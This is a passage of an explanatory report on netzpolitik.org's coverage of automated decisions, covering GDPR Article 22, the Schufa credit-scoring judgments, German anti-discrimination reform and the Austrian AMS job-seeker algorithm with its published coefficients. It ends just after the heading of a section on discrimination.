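# netzpolitik.org's reporting on automated decisions in welfare and public administration

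## The news site and the law on automated decisions

netzpolitik.org is a German-language news site, based in Berlin, that covers digital rights: surveillance, data protection, freedom of information and the state's use of software. For years it has reported on systems that score or sort people. Its main cases are an algorithm that the AMS, Austria's public employment service, built to group job seekers by their prospects; the automation of Germany's Federal Employment Agency and its job centres; and the credit scores of Schufa, Germany's largest private credit agency. The site treats all of them as problems of discrimination and accountability.

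Markus Beckedahl founded the site and ran it from 2002, according to *Autorenportraits*, a set of author biographies on the site's server. He has since left. According to the site's description of itself, reproduced in the directory Motherbase, it has been reporting since 2004 and has 16 permanent employees as well as freelancers. The site has no advertising or paywall, and readers provide almost all of its funding. In the third quarter of 2026, donations made up 218,843 of its 228,638 euros of income, just under 96 percent, while staff cost 232,571 euros, according to the accounts in *Unsere Einnahmen und Ausgaben und Druck im Kessel* (2026). On 5 December 2026 the year-end appeal was still 340,018 euros short, according to the page for a podcast episode by Dachwitz (2026), *Hey Leute, wir brauchen übrigens noch fast 500.000 Euro*. Peteranderl (2018), in a portrait for a journalists' trade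 magazine, wrote that funding from readers let the site start its research early and continue it for a long time. Beckedahl told the magazine that it also paid for a focus on Brussels, which most media cannot afford because it bores their readers.

On its donation page, *Die Hütte brennt! Wir gehen rein* (2026) ("The house is on fire! We're going in"), netzpolitik.org promises that its staff read bills in the original and publish the documents they obtain. For example, it published the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a restricted negotiating draft on data protection. For its reports on automated decisions, the site also files freedom-of-information requests, uses the government's answers to parliamentary questions, interviews groups that represent the people affected and publishes guest comments.

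The site does not claim to be neutral. Its donation page describes its work as taking a stance, reporting factually and giving civil society a voice. According to the appeal *Uns fehlen noch 477.000 Euro!* (2026), staff also appear as expert witnesses against new surveillance powers, so they take part in some of the disputes they cover. The stance is plainest in the opinion pieces. In *Die Woche, als ein Kompetenzzentrum Misstrauen erzeugte*, a weekly letter to readers, Biselli (2026) attacked a new Federal Employment Agency centre against organised benefit fraud and wrote that machines for generating suspicion would certainly not bring social security to those who need it. The same page lists a polemic, labelled "comment", against AI cameras at railway stations.

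Readers therefore have more reason to trust the documents, dates and quoted replies in a report than its choice of subject or its emphasis. The site's journalists look for systems that worry them, and its donors share their concern. A sorting system that harms nobody is unlikely to be covered, so a large number of critical articles is little evidence of how common the harm is. Still, not every report fits this stance. The site's topic page (*Schlagwort*, "keyword") on the regulation of algorithms includes a report on a US study that did not confirm the popular thesis that YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers.

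### Preparing, steering and making a decision

An invented case helps explain the law. Ms Demir, a single mother with a part-time job, applies to a benefits office for a housing supplement of 300 euros a month. The office's software could handle her claim in quite different ways.

The program could prepare the decision by reading her wage slips, adding up her income and giving a caseworker a draft calculation to check and sign. It could also steer the decision by calculating a score, here the predicted probability that her claim contains false statements, and sending every claim above a threshold to a special check. A caseworker still signs, but the file arrives with a warning and her payment is delayed. Or the program could make the decision itself. It would compare her income with the limit, refuse the claim and post the letter without anyone at the office opening the file.

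The score is a form of profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person. Adding up wage slips isn't profiling, so an office can fully automate a decision without profiling anyone. It can also profile all its clients and still have staff make the decisions. Most disputes about the AMS algorithm and the Federal Employment Agency's systems concern steering, where the law is least clear.

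### Article 22, element by element

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied in Germany and Austria since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, with or without profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The rule covers only a *decision*, meaning something that settles a matter for a particular person. The refusal of Ms Demir's claim is a decision, but the draft calculation is not, as long as the caseworker really checks it. In a 2023 case about Schufa, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it, even though a score looks like mere preparation. If a private firm supplied Ms Demir's risk score and the office followed such scores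 almost every time, the firm's scoring would count as an automated decision.

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but a human signature at the end does not necessarily take a decision out of its scope. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), a report for netzpolitik.org, describes a Dutch case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems had flagged suspected fraud. Uber pointed to human reviewers, but for three of the four drivers the court found no proof of meaningful human intervention, because nobody had heard the drivers and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had the information and authority to change the outcome. By that standard, Ms Demir's case falls outside Article 22 if her caseworker has her file, time to read it and the power to overrule the warning. It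 probably stays within Article 22 if the caseworker clicks through two hundred warnings a day, though an outsider could not tell which kind of review took place.

The *effect* must be legal or similarly significant. Refusing a benefit changes what Ms Demir can legally demand, so that effect is legal. The special check is harder to classify. Two months without rent money would very likely count as similarly significant, but a two-day delay hardly would.

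Even where all of this applies, Article 22 allows automated decisions in three situations. The first is when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person. This matters to Uber and to banks but not to a benefits office, since Ms Demir has no contract with it. The second is when the person explicitly consents. The office could add a consent box to its form, but under the GDPR's recitals, consent given to a public authority is unlikely to be freely given, and Ms Demir depends on this one for her rent money. The third is when an EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. In German social law, section 31a of the Tenth Book of the Social Code lets authorities issue fully automatic decisions if nothing about the individual case calls for an official. It also requires them to consider relevant details from the applicant that the automatic procedure would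 miss.

Article 22 itself sets the minimum safeguards for the contract and consent exceptions. The person can state her view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Where a statute authorises the automation, that statute must provide the safeguards. Sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, may be used in an automated decision only with explicit consent or on a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest.

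Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to an explanation. If Ms Demir asks, the office must tell her that an automated decision took place and give her meaningful information about its logic, significance and intended consequences. If the program refused her claim by itself, she can ask which of her data it used and how they led to the refusal. But the law guarantees this only for decisions within Article 22. An office that successfully describes its score as an aid for caseworkers avoids both the restriction and the duty to explain the score, though Ms Demir keeps her ordinary right to a copy of her data. Drivers have used the right to an explanation successfully against Uber and its competitor Ola. Six Uber drivers asked how the platform's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings, and Ola drivers brought a similar case. In 2023, Turki reports, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies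 to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain systems.

### How a model disadvantages a group it never names

None of these rules addresses whether a decision is fair between groups. *Algorithmenbasierte Diskriminierung* (2022), a policy brief by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, argues that people choose the steps and criteria of an algorithm and that the decisions often rest on data sets with a history. It therefore rejects as a fallacy the claim, often made by operators, that automation remedies prejudice because a program has none.

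Suppose Ms Demir's office wants to predict false claims and, to be safe, leaves nationality and origin out of the model. It has 1,000 old claims from a northern postcode, where many immigrants live, and 1,000 from a southern one. In both, 5 percent of claims contain a false statement. But caseworkers used to distrust claimants in the north, so they examined 400 claims there and only 100 in the south. They found 20 false claims in the north and 5 in the south. A model that predicts recorded false claims per application will give northerners a risk of 2 percent and southerners 0.5 percent, although both groups make false claims equally often. The office then directs its next checks to the north and finds more false claims there, which go into the next data set.

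The postcode here is a proxy, a data item that stands in for a protected trait, so deleting the trait itself changes nothing. The example also supports AlgorithmWatch's point about human choices. If the office had counted false claims per check instead of per application, both postcodes would have had a rate of 5 percent. If the true rates differ, however, the proxy does carry information, and the dispute is over whether Ms Demir should wait for her money because of what other people in her postcode did.

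Under Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (Allgemeines Gleichbehandlungsgesetz, AGG) of 2006, *direct* discrimination means treating someone worse than a comparable person because of a protected trait, such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability or age. *Indirect* discrimination means using a criterion that looks neutral but puts people with such a trait at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. A model that deducted ten points from women for being women would discriminate directly, while the postcode model might discriminate indirectly.

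Real systems are not always easy to classify as direct or indirect discrimination. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a system linked dual nationality with a higher risk of fraud, and authorities demanded years of payments back from about 20,000 families, most of whom had what Dutch statistics called a non-western background. That is close to direct discrimination, but the AGG protects ethnic origin and does not list nationality, so the classification would still be open to dispute under German law. Niekrenz (2024) gives a clearer example of indirect discrimination. The delivery service Deliveroo assigned orders partly by a reliability score, and riders could lose points for taking part in a strike. The rule applied to everyone who missed a shift, but it particularly disadvantaged strikers, who won in court.

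Ms Demir would struggle to do the same. To show that the postcode hurts immigrants as a group, she needs figures on other people's claims, and the GDPR gives her access only to her own data.

### The equal treatment act and its reform

This problem of proof was central to a legal opinion that Ferda Ataman, Germany's Federal Commissioner for Anti-Discrimination, presented in August 2023. The law professors Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann and Emanuel Towfigh had written it for her agency; its English title begins *The General Equal Treatment Act and the protection against discrimination*. They saw the data as a key weakness, because usually neither the users of a system nor the people it assesses can tell whether the data are correct or even suited to the purpose.

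Markus Reuter covered the opinion for netzpolitik.org. According to the summary in *Schlagwort*, his report led with the demands that the AGG cover automated decision systems and that courts reverse the burden of proof, because the people affected cannot know exactly how the systems work. The headline said that the act "soll" be adapted, which can mean "should" or "is going to", but so far only "should" has proved accurate.

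Section 22 of the act already eases the burden of proof somewhat. A claimant has to prove facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then prove that there was none. With a human boss, such facts might be a remark or a badly worded job advertisement. A score provides no such remarks, which is the best argument for easing the burden further. A serious objection follows from the opinion's own diagnosis. If users cannot see into the system either, a landlord who buys a credit score would have to disprove discrimination in a model that somebody else built and keeps secret. A reversed burden therefore makes more sense together with duties for the suppliers. A motion in the Bundestag, the German parliament, would make service providers and platform operators responsible for ensuring that systems are free of discrimination. It would also require audits, documentation and transparency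 for systems that make individual decisions or largely prepare them.

The government's bill includes none of this. Hausding (2026), in *Erste Lesung zur Novelle des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes*, announced the first reading for 11 June 2026, and von Stosch (2026), in *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz*, reports a public committee hearing on 5 October. The draft would give people four months instead of two to assert a claim. Stein (2026), in *Diskriminierungsschutz im Arbeitsverhältnis ist eine Machtfrage*, considers this change beside the point because the difficulty lies in enforcing the law at all. Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* ("A new law for yesterday"), criticise the draft for leaving out algorithmic discrimination. They cite a delivery service that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its face recognition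 failed to recognise him.

The omission does not make discrimination by software legal. The trade union federation DGB wants the act to name algorithmic decisions "in the interest of legal clarity", which suggests that the existing definitions may already cover them. Claimants would still lack certainty and evidence. The debate matters less for welfare than the coverage might suggest, because the current AGG leaves benefits under the Social Code to a separate, narrower ban in that code. Reforming the AGG would do more for people rejected by a landlord or an employer than for Ms Demir.

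### Where the EU rules are heading

Article 22 may change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a bill that amends several digital laws at once. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports an estimate that it could save businesses up to 5 billion euros by 2029. Under the current contract exception, a driver or borrower can argue that automation was not necessary because a human could have decided just as well. Turki explains that under the Commission's text, a possible human alternative would no longer be enough to show this. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who studied the proposal for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the new wording to the Uber deactivations and concluded that the company would have been in a stronger position. This change would not affect Ms Demir, because her office relies on a statute. She might be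 affected by another change, which would widen the grounds for refusing access requests that serve a purpose other than data protection, such as collecting evidence for a dispute.

The member states seem to have rejected the proposed weakening of Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital rights network EDRi, noted that an early compromise draft in the Council, where the governments negotiate, no longer contained it. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026, according to its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's summary the next day, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reports but does not mention Article 22. This omission is consistent with the weakening having stayed out of the final position, but does not prove it.

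The European Parliament was still debating the file in mid-November and has no position yet. Its members discussed a first draft report in July, according to Tar (2026) in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*. They have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Negotiations with the Council cannot start until Parliament agrees on a position, and Article 22 applies unchanged for now.

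The EU AI Act classes as high-risk the systems that authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits. It also classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a separate omnibus on AI, which became law in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Rijo reports.

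## Schufa credit scores and the 2023 EU court ruling

The rule that a score can itself be an automated decision comes from a dispute over a bank loan. Austrian courts later applied it to the AMS algorithm, and it now shapes arguments about scoring by public offices.

Schufa holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population of Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a complaint report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). The data include current accounts, credit cards, loans, missed payments and personal insolvencies. Banks, landlords, energy suppliers and telephone companies ask Schufa about a customer before signing a contract, and many people first encounter Schufa when they open an account or want a mobile phone.

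Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention* explains that Schufa calculates a score by assigning a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicting her behaviour from the group's. If 860 of 1,000 comparable people repaid their loans as agreed, a new applicant would get a score of about 86 percent. A bank that expects 14 of every 100 such loans to fail will probably refuse her, though neither she nor the bank can know whether she would have repaid.

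For years, customers refused by a bank struggled to get an explanation. Blasek (2025) depicts the problem as a triangle of customer, bank and Schufa. The bank did not explain the score because it had not calculated it, and Schufa offered only general information because it said it had made no decision. Both answers were partly true, which made the arrangement hard to challenge.

### Twelve criteria instead of a table

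Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes one of Schufa's older letters to consumers, which a man received in October 2023. It listed every score that Schufa had sent to companies about him in the previous twelve months. Each score came with a rating level, a probability that he would pay, and marks between "++" and "–" for types of data such as earlier payment problems or the length of his credit history. The probability varied between 2.13 and 22.43 percent for enquiries from the same bank, and Schufa did not explain why.

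Schufa introduced a new scoring method on 17 March 2026, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. The new score is calculated in points from twelve criteria, so consumers can see where they lose points. The criteria include the age of a person's oldest credit card, how long they have lived at their address and how many credit enquiries companies have made about them.

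The consumer centres collected complaints about the new score between March and May 2026. One man with more than 300,000 euros in liquid assets and no debts felt "damaged" by a score of 695. Another complainant compared prices regularly and lost points for changing providers. A third wanted to correct Schufa's record of how long he had lived at his address, and Schufa asked for a certificate of residence that he would have had to pay for. Several people had dropped from a top rating to "good" or "acceptable" although their finances had not changed.

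vzbv itself warns that these are particularly striking cases and allow no conclusion about frequency. A drop on the day of the changeover is also weak evidence of an error, because the two scales are not directly comparable. The complaint of a 22-year-old is harder to dismiss. He has a short credit history and a short record at his address because he is 22, and he loses points for both. The age of a credit card thus works partly as a proxy for the age of its owner. Whether young people with short histories really default more often is an empirical question, and individual complaints cannot settle it.

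The federal government says in its answer to a parliamentary question, Deutscher Bundestag's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026), that it has no findings on how many entries at credit agencies are wrong, and refers to the data protection authorities of the federal states. It defends scoring in principle, arguing that companies that deliver before they are paid have a legitimate interest in a customer's creditworthiness, and that customers who pay reliably benefit too. It is also funding a project on criteria for a "fair open" scoring system that is due to run until the end of 2026.

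### Case C-634/21

A bank refused the woman behind the EU case a loan after receiving her Schufa score. She asked Schufa to delete entries she considered wrong and to explain the calculation. Schufa told her that her score was 85.96 percent and described its method in general terms, but withheld the rest as a business secret. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, the state where Schufa has its seat. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, according to a chronology by the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024). She sued the state, and in October 2021 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden asked the EU Court of Justice whether calculating such a score is already an automated decision under Article 22. The case is therefore called *OQ v Land Hessen* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), and Schufa was only an intervener.

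Schufa argued that it only supplies information and that its customers make the decisions. The EU court rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. *To Score Is to Decide* (Nathan Genicot, Verfassungsblog, 2023) goes through the reasoning. Nobody disputed that Schufa produces its scores automatically or that refusing a loan is the sort of decision Article 22 covers. The open question was whether Schufa or the bank made the decision. The EU court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding of fact that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". It reasoned that if the bank practically always follows the score, producing the score counts as making the decision.

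The second argument concerned a gap in protection that would leave customers without an effective right to an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, a customer could demand an explanation only from the bank, which does not know how Schufa calculates its scores. Schufa does know, but it would not have to explain them because it would not have made a decision. The court closed this gap by treating Schufa's calculation of the score as a decision.

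Under the decisive-role test, scoring is an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on the score when it establishes, carries out or ends a contract. The same score can therefore be a decision at a bank that follows it blindly and mere information at a bank that treats it as one factor among several. Schufa cannot tell in advance how a bank will use the score, although the GDPR requires disclosure of some information about automated decisions before the processing starts. Genicot mentions the simpler solution of treating every score from a credit agency as a decision. US law goes in this direction by requiring agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone later uses the scores.

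The court also set no threshold. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, points out that "almost all cases" was clearly enough, but nobody knows whether 70 percent would be, or how a customer would prove any percentage in court. The ruling did not make Schufa's business illegal, since a national law can authorise automated decisions. The court left the Wiesbaden judges to examine whether section 31 of the German Federal Data Protection Act was such a law, and they had already expressed serious doubts.

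Schufa replied that its scores were important but usually not the only factor in a contract, and that most of its customers could go on as before. That does not settle whether banks draw strongly on the score, since a bank can consider several factors and still rely heavily on one. Other critics called the ruling a Pyrrhic victory for consumers, because banks that are no longer allowed to rely on the score will ask for payslips instead and take longer. Hoffmann sees a benefit in this, since people with a bad score would get a chance to prove their creditworthiness in another way.

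The court's reasoning applies well beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner called it ground-breaking for AI-based decisions in the press release *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023). The reasoning fits most naturally where one organisation calculates a score and another makes the decision. An authority that does both cannot shift responsibility to another organisation, but it still matters how closely its staff follow the score.

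The Wiesbaden court decided the woman's case on 19 November 2025, almost two years after the EU ruling and more than seven years after her complaint. It held that Schufa had violated her right of access by not explaining which factors and weights produced her score of 85.96 percent, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

netzpolitik.org returned to the EU ruling in a guest comment, Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"). Beata Hubrig writes there that the EU court put a stop to the game of ping-pong between bank and agency but left the people affected with a monster of civil procedure. A rejected customer had to prove that the score decided her case, and the proof lay in the bank's internal files.

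### The judgments of October 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with this problem in four parallel cases on 21 October 2026. The man with the puzzling table had brought one of them. The regional court in Chemnitz had dismissed his claim for an explanation, but the higher regional court in Dresden had then ordered Schufa to disclose, among other things, the weighting of the criteria that most influenced his score. Schufa appealed, and the Federal Court set aside the Dresden judgments and sent the cases back.

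The Federal Court agreed with the man that two of the three conditions of Article 22 were met, because calculating the score is a decision and rests solely on automated processing. On the third condition, it held that the Dresden judges were wrong to treat the score's actual effect on him as irrelevant. The court said a score affects a person significantly only if a company relies heavily on it when deciding about a contract. Without such an effect, Schufa owes no detailed explanation. This probably excludes the man's "base score" of 20.22 percent, since Schufa says it calculates that figure only for the consumer's information and sends it to nobody. The Dresden court now has to check whether that is true.

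The judges then made the effect much easier to prove. The customer has to show that Schufa sent a score to a company and that the company, or an affiliated one, took an adverse decision at around the same time. A court will then presume that the decision was largely due to the score, unless Schufa can cast doubt on that presumption. Six higher regional courts, including those in Munich and Stuttgart, had been stricter. The Federal Court also rejected the objection that banking law obliges banks to examine creditworthiness themselves. It reasoned that such a duty does not show how much weight the score has in practice.

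Ms Demir's case illustrates both rules. She plans to borrow 4,000 euros for a used car, and in September she asks Schufa how it weighs her data, to be prepared. Schufa must send her a copy of her data, but it does not have to explain the weighting because no company has yet made a decision based on her score.

Suppose a woman applies to a bank in October. Schufa sends the bank her score on Monday, and on Wednesday the bank refuses her with a form letter. Under the 2023 ruling alone, she would have to prove that this bank relies heavily on Schufa scores, and the bank would tell her that it considers many factors. Under the new presumption, she needs only the entry showing that Schufa sent a score on Monday and the refusal dated Wednesday. Schufa can still defend itself, for instance by proving that the bank rejects everyone with her income, whatever their score. Otherwise, it must explain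 which of her data it used, how it assessed them and how it weighted them against one another.

Ms Demir won't get a formula or a description of every step of the calculation. But Pfitzer reports that the 2023 letter, with its plus and minus signs, would not have been enough, and that Schufa would also have had to address obvious puzzles such as the widely differing probabilities. The company can't simply invoke a trade secret either; a court or a supervisory authority has to weigh the secret against the customer's interest. The explanation does not get Ms Demir the car, but it might help with her next application.

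### Hubrig's objection

Hubrig welcomes the presumption, which she calls the lightning-and-thunder rule. If Schufa transmits a score (the lightning) and the company then refuses (the thunder), the court assumes a connection. She objects that only people who have already lost the loan or the flat may find out what the system calculates. In her view, the court has reduced a right of informational self-determination to a tool for limiting damage afterwards. She argues that citizens in a democracy should be able to question the systems that govern their lives before those systems exclude them. She also rejects the view that the judgments concern only an obsolete model, since they interpret the GDPR and so apply to other scoring systems as well.

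Her account of the judgments is right on the main point. Ms Demir's enquiry in September fails. But she goes too far when she writes that the burden of proof is reversed. In principle the burden stays with the customer, and Schufa only has to cast doubt on the presumption, rather than prove that the score played no part.

Her criticism of the Federal Court is also harsher than the law justifies. Article 15(1)(h) ties the right to an explanation to automated decisions, and the EU court had already ruled that whether a score counts as one depends on what the recipient does with it. The Dresden judges read the law more generously, but the Federal Court's reading follows quite naturally from the decisive-role test. Her objection applies better to the test itself, and the American rule that Genicot describes shows that a legislature could choose differently.

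Ms Demir still has some control before the damage is done. She can read her data in September and have a wrong entry corrected or deleted, but she can't see which entry matters. If she has ten entries and time to dispute only two, she needs to know their weights, so Hubrig's complaint has merit here.

Schufa presented the outcome as a success, and formally it was one, because its appeals succeeded and it owes these four people nothing further for now. But they may reword their claims and try again in Dresden, with a presumption they did not have before. Schufa's standard defence, that its customers decide for themselves, is also harder to make. A general assertion used to be enough, but Schufa now has to support it for a particular refusal, and will often need the bank's help to do so.

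### Section 37a

The legislature had meanwhile replaced the doubtful basis in German law with section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Bundestag passed it on 17 April 2026 as part of an act on consumer credit, and it has been in force since 20 November. The section uses the exception for national laws in Article 22 to let a scoring agency make what amounts to an automated decision if the agency meets certain conditions. According to the government, these conditions specify which categories of data may go into a score and impose duties of transparency and information. People still enforce their individual rights under the GDPR.

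The choice of data caused the most argument. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) welcomed the aim of legal certainty but objected that the draft of February 2026 banned address data without exception. Such a ban would rule out the postcode as a proxy. Its effect on a criterion like how long someone has lived at an address is less clear. That criterion does not indicate anything about the neighbourhood, but it still counts against people who move for work.

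vzbv expects the section to strengthen consumers' rights but lists questions that it considers unresolved, among them how to take account of individual hardship and whether the rules reliably cover all external credit scores. For Hubrig's argument, a great deal depends on how courts read the new information duties. If they apply to anyone who asks, Ms Demir could get in November what she could not get in September. If they apply only after a refusal, little changes for her.

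### The data that Schufa kept

In July 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that Schufa also stores historical data on millions of people: old loans and credit cards, seizures, personal insolvencies, and debts that people had often paid off years before. netzpolitik.org reported on the investigation the same month in *Schufa speichert alte Datensätze über Millionen von Menschen* (Reuter 2026). Consumers who ask Schufa for a copy of their data do not receive these records. Schufa used the records to show business customers how well the new score works, and these customers could also retrieve a person's score as of a past date.

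The findings in Reuter's article concern tests and past Schufa scores. The introduction raises the question of whether having been broke when young still affects the score of someone who is fine today, so a hurried reader might conclude that old debts lower current scores. About two hours after publication, netzpolitik.org clarified the introduction.

Schufa denies that it runs a "historical database". It says it keeps archived records for data protection checks, testing, development and its legal defence, and that it has a duty to keep them. Part of this is plausible, because testing a forecast of repayment requires old cases in which the outcome is known. Ruth Janal, a law professor in Bayreuth, accepts that checking the score's reliability may justify some storage but told NDR that a much smaller data set would do. She sees no legal basis for keeping such data indefinitely for unspecified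 purposes, and says that past scores are none of the customers' business. On the same day as its scoring judgment, the EU court also held that private agencies may not store data from public registers for longer than the registers do.

Schufa's position on access is weaker. It argues that consumers mainly want to know their current creditworthiness and the data that influence it. That may well be true of most consumers, but the right to a copy covers the data a company processes, whether or not the company thinks consumers are interested in them. By July, the Hessian data protection commissioner had been examining both questions for more than a year.

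On 26 August the data protection organisation noyb sent Schufa a formal warning letter, the usual step before a suit for an injunction. According to its privacy notice, Schufa deletes paid collection claims, for example, after three years, but noyb accuses it of only hiding them. noyb's *„Schattendatenbank“-Skandal* puts the number of people potentially affected at 69 million, which is an upper limit because it counts everyone on whom Schufa has data. Reuter (2026), in *Datenschützer mahnen Schufa ab*, reported for netzpolitik.org that noyb had also opened a list for people interested in a class action and thought damages of up to 500 euros per person conceivable. Schufa rejected the accusations, and in September noyb announced that it would sue. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

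A further dispute began on 30 September, when ntv's *Bericht* (2026) covered investigations according to which Schufa also uses credit scores that consumers cannot see. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can obtain additional creditworthiness data on request, and that Schufa rejected the charge that it is less transparent than it claims. The Federal Court's judgments three weeks later made the dispute legally relevant, because the right to an explanation depends on the score that a company received. A refused customer who studies her twelve criteria may be looking at a different score from the one the company received, and she would have to ask Schufa which one it sent.

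## The Austrian algorithm that sorted job seekers

Schufa sells its scores to companies that make their own decisions, whereas the AMS wanted to score its clients and use the results in its own offices. Its system, AMAS (from the German for "labour market opportunities assistance system"), predicted job seekers' chances of finding work and suggested which of three groups to put them in, which affected the help they were offered. Bachberger-Strolz, in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, traces the idea to about 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the budget for helping job seekers. The AMS announced the system in October 2018, began testing it a month later and planned to make it compulsory for its advisers from 1 January 2021.

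The oldest report listed on netzpolitik.org's AMS topic page (*Schlagwort*) covers sharp criticism by researchers, described in the headline as the "next round" of the dispute. According to the report's introduction, the case could become an example of how public authorities should not handle the technology. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech et al., 2020) is one such critique, based on the developers' documents and the AMS's answers to official inquiries.

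### How the model calculated a chance

The Viennese research firm Synthesis built the model for the AMS. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes the method, a logistic regression. It takes cases from 2015 and 2016 with known outcomes and finds the weight for each trait that best fits who found work and who did not. The AMS defined short-term success as at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and long-term success as 180 days within two years.

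The algorithm used 96 models, one for each combination of the two targets, four populations and twelve points in a spell of unemployment. The four populations were people with a complete four-year record, young people, migrants and people with a fragmented work history. Holl and colleagues published the coefficients of one model, which predicted short-term success at the start of a spell for people with a complete record.

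| Trait | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Constant | +0.10 |
| Female | −0.14 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 |
| Apprenticeship or vocational school | +0.28 |
| Upper secondary school or university | +0.01 |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Production occupation | +0.17 |
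| District type 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | −0.34 / −0.18 / −0.83 / −0.82 |
| In work less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 |
| Earlier AMS cases in one / two / three or more of those years | +0.65 / +1.19 / +1.98 |
| An earlier case of 180 days or more | −0.80 |
| Earlier AMS measure: supportive / training / subsidised job | −0.57 / −0.21 / −0.43 |

Someone with none of the traits gets only the constant. He is an Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling, no care duties and no health impairment. He works in services, lives in a district of the most favourable type, and was in work for at least three quarters of the past four years without any earlier AMS case. For everyone else, the model adds the applicable coefficients to the constant. The sum *s* is on the log-odds scale, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−*s*) turns it into a probability. A sum of 0.10 gives 52 percent, and an apprenticeship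 raises it to 0.38, or 59 percent. The −0.14 for women therefore does not lower the probability by fourteen percentage points.

Suppose Mr Gruber and Ms Huber are both Austrian, 35 years old and trained through an apprenticeship. Both work in services, live in a type 3 district and have had one short spell of unemployment in the past four years. His sum is 0.10 − 0.13 + 0.28 − 0.18 + 0.65 = 0.72, which gives 67 percent. Hers is 0.58, or 64 percent. Looking after a child would lower her score to 61 percent but leave his unchanged. The threshold for the high group is 66 percent, so with or without a child, he is in the high group and she is in the middle group. A man exactly at the threshold would score about 63 percent if he were a woman.

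Sex has one of the smaller weights in the table. Turning 50 would take the man at the threshold from 66 to 52 percent. Some of the largest weights concern a person's history with the AMS. Someone with cases in three of the past four years gets a large bonus, probably because seasonal workers lose their jobs often and find new ones quickly. People who have taken an AMS training course get a deduction. This does not show that the course harmed them, because the AMS may have sent people with poorer prospects on courses.

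### Three groups, and who got what

People with a short-term chance above 66 percent went into the high group, those with a long-term chance below 25 percent into the low group, and everyone else into the middle group. The AMS explained the planned consequences to Austria's ombud for equal treatment in a letter, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019). The high group would get light support and no lengthy courses, because courses tended to prolong their unemployment. The middle group would get more intensive advice in the AMS offices. People in the low group could choose between those offices and external providers, which offered at least twice as much support per person. Particularly expensive measures, such as intensive training for skilled trades, would be offered only if an adviser or the external provider expected them to succeed.

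The low group might therefore get more conversation and less training, which helps explain why the AMS and its critics described the same plan so differently. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the low group had access to 90 to 95 percent of the support measures but not to expensive specialised training.

The accuracy figures came from the developers and the AMS. According to Allhutter and colleagues, the developers' document stated that 80 to 84 percent of predictions for the high group were correct, and 81 to 91 percent for the low group. The AMS gave figures of at least 80 percent for the high group and at least 85 percent for the low group. It said that up to 15 of every 100 people assigned to the low group would find six months' work after all. It also wrote that it had set the thresholds to reach this accuracy.

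That makes the figures less impressive. They measure how many of the people the model put in a group belong there, but not how many people who belong there it put elsewhere. Allhutter and colleagues also found no figures for the middle group or for most of the 96 models. The AMS's best reply is that the system should be compared with advisers working without a computer. Austria's Ombudsman Board, which examined the system, reported that advisers rated people's chances lower than the software did. That doesn't necessarily mean the advisers were less accurate.

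### The discrimination argument

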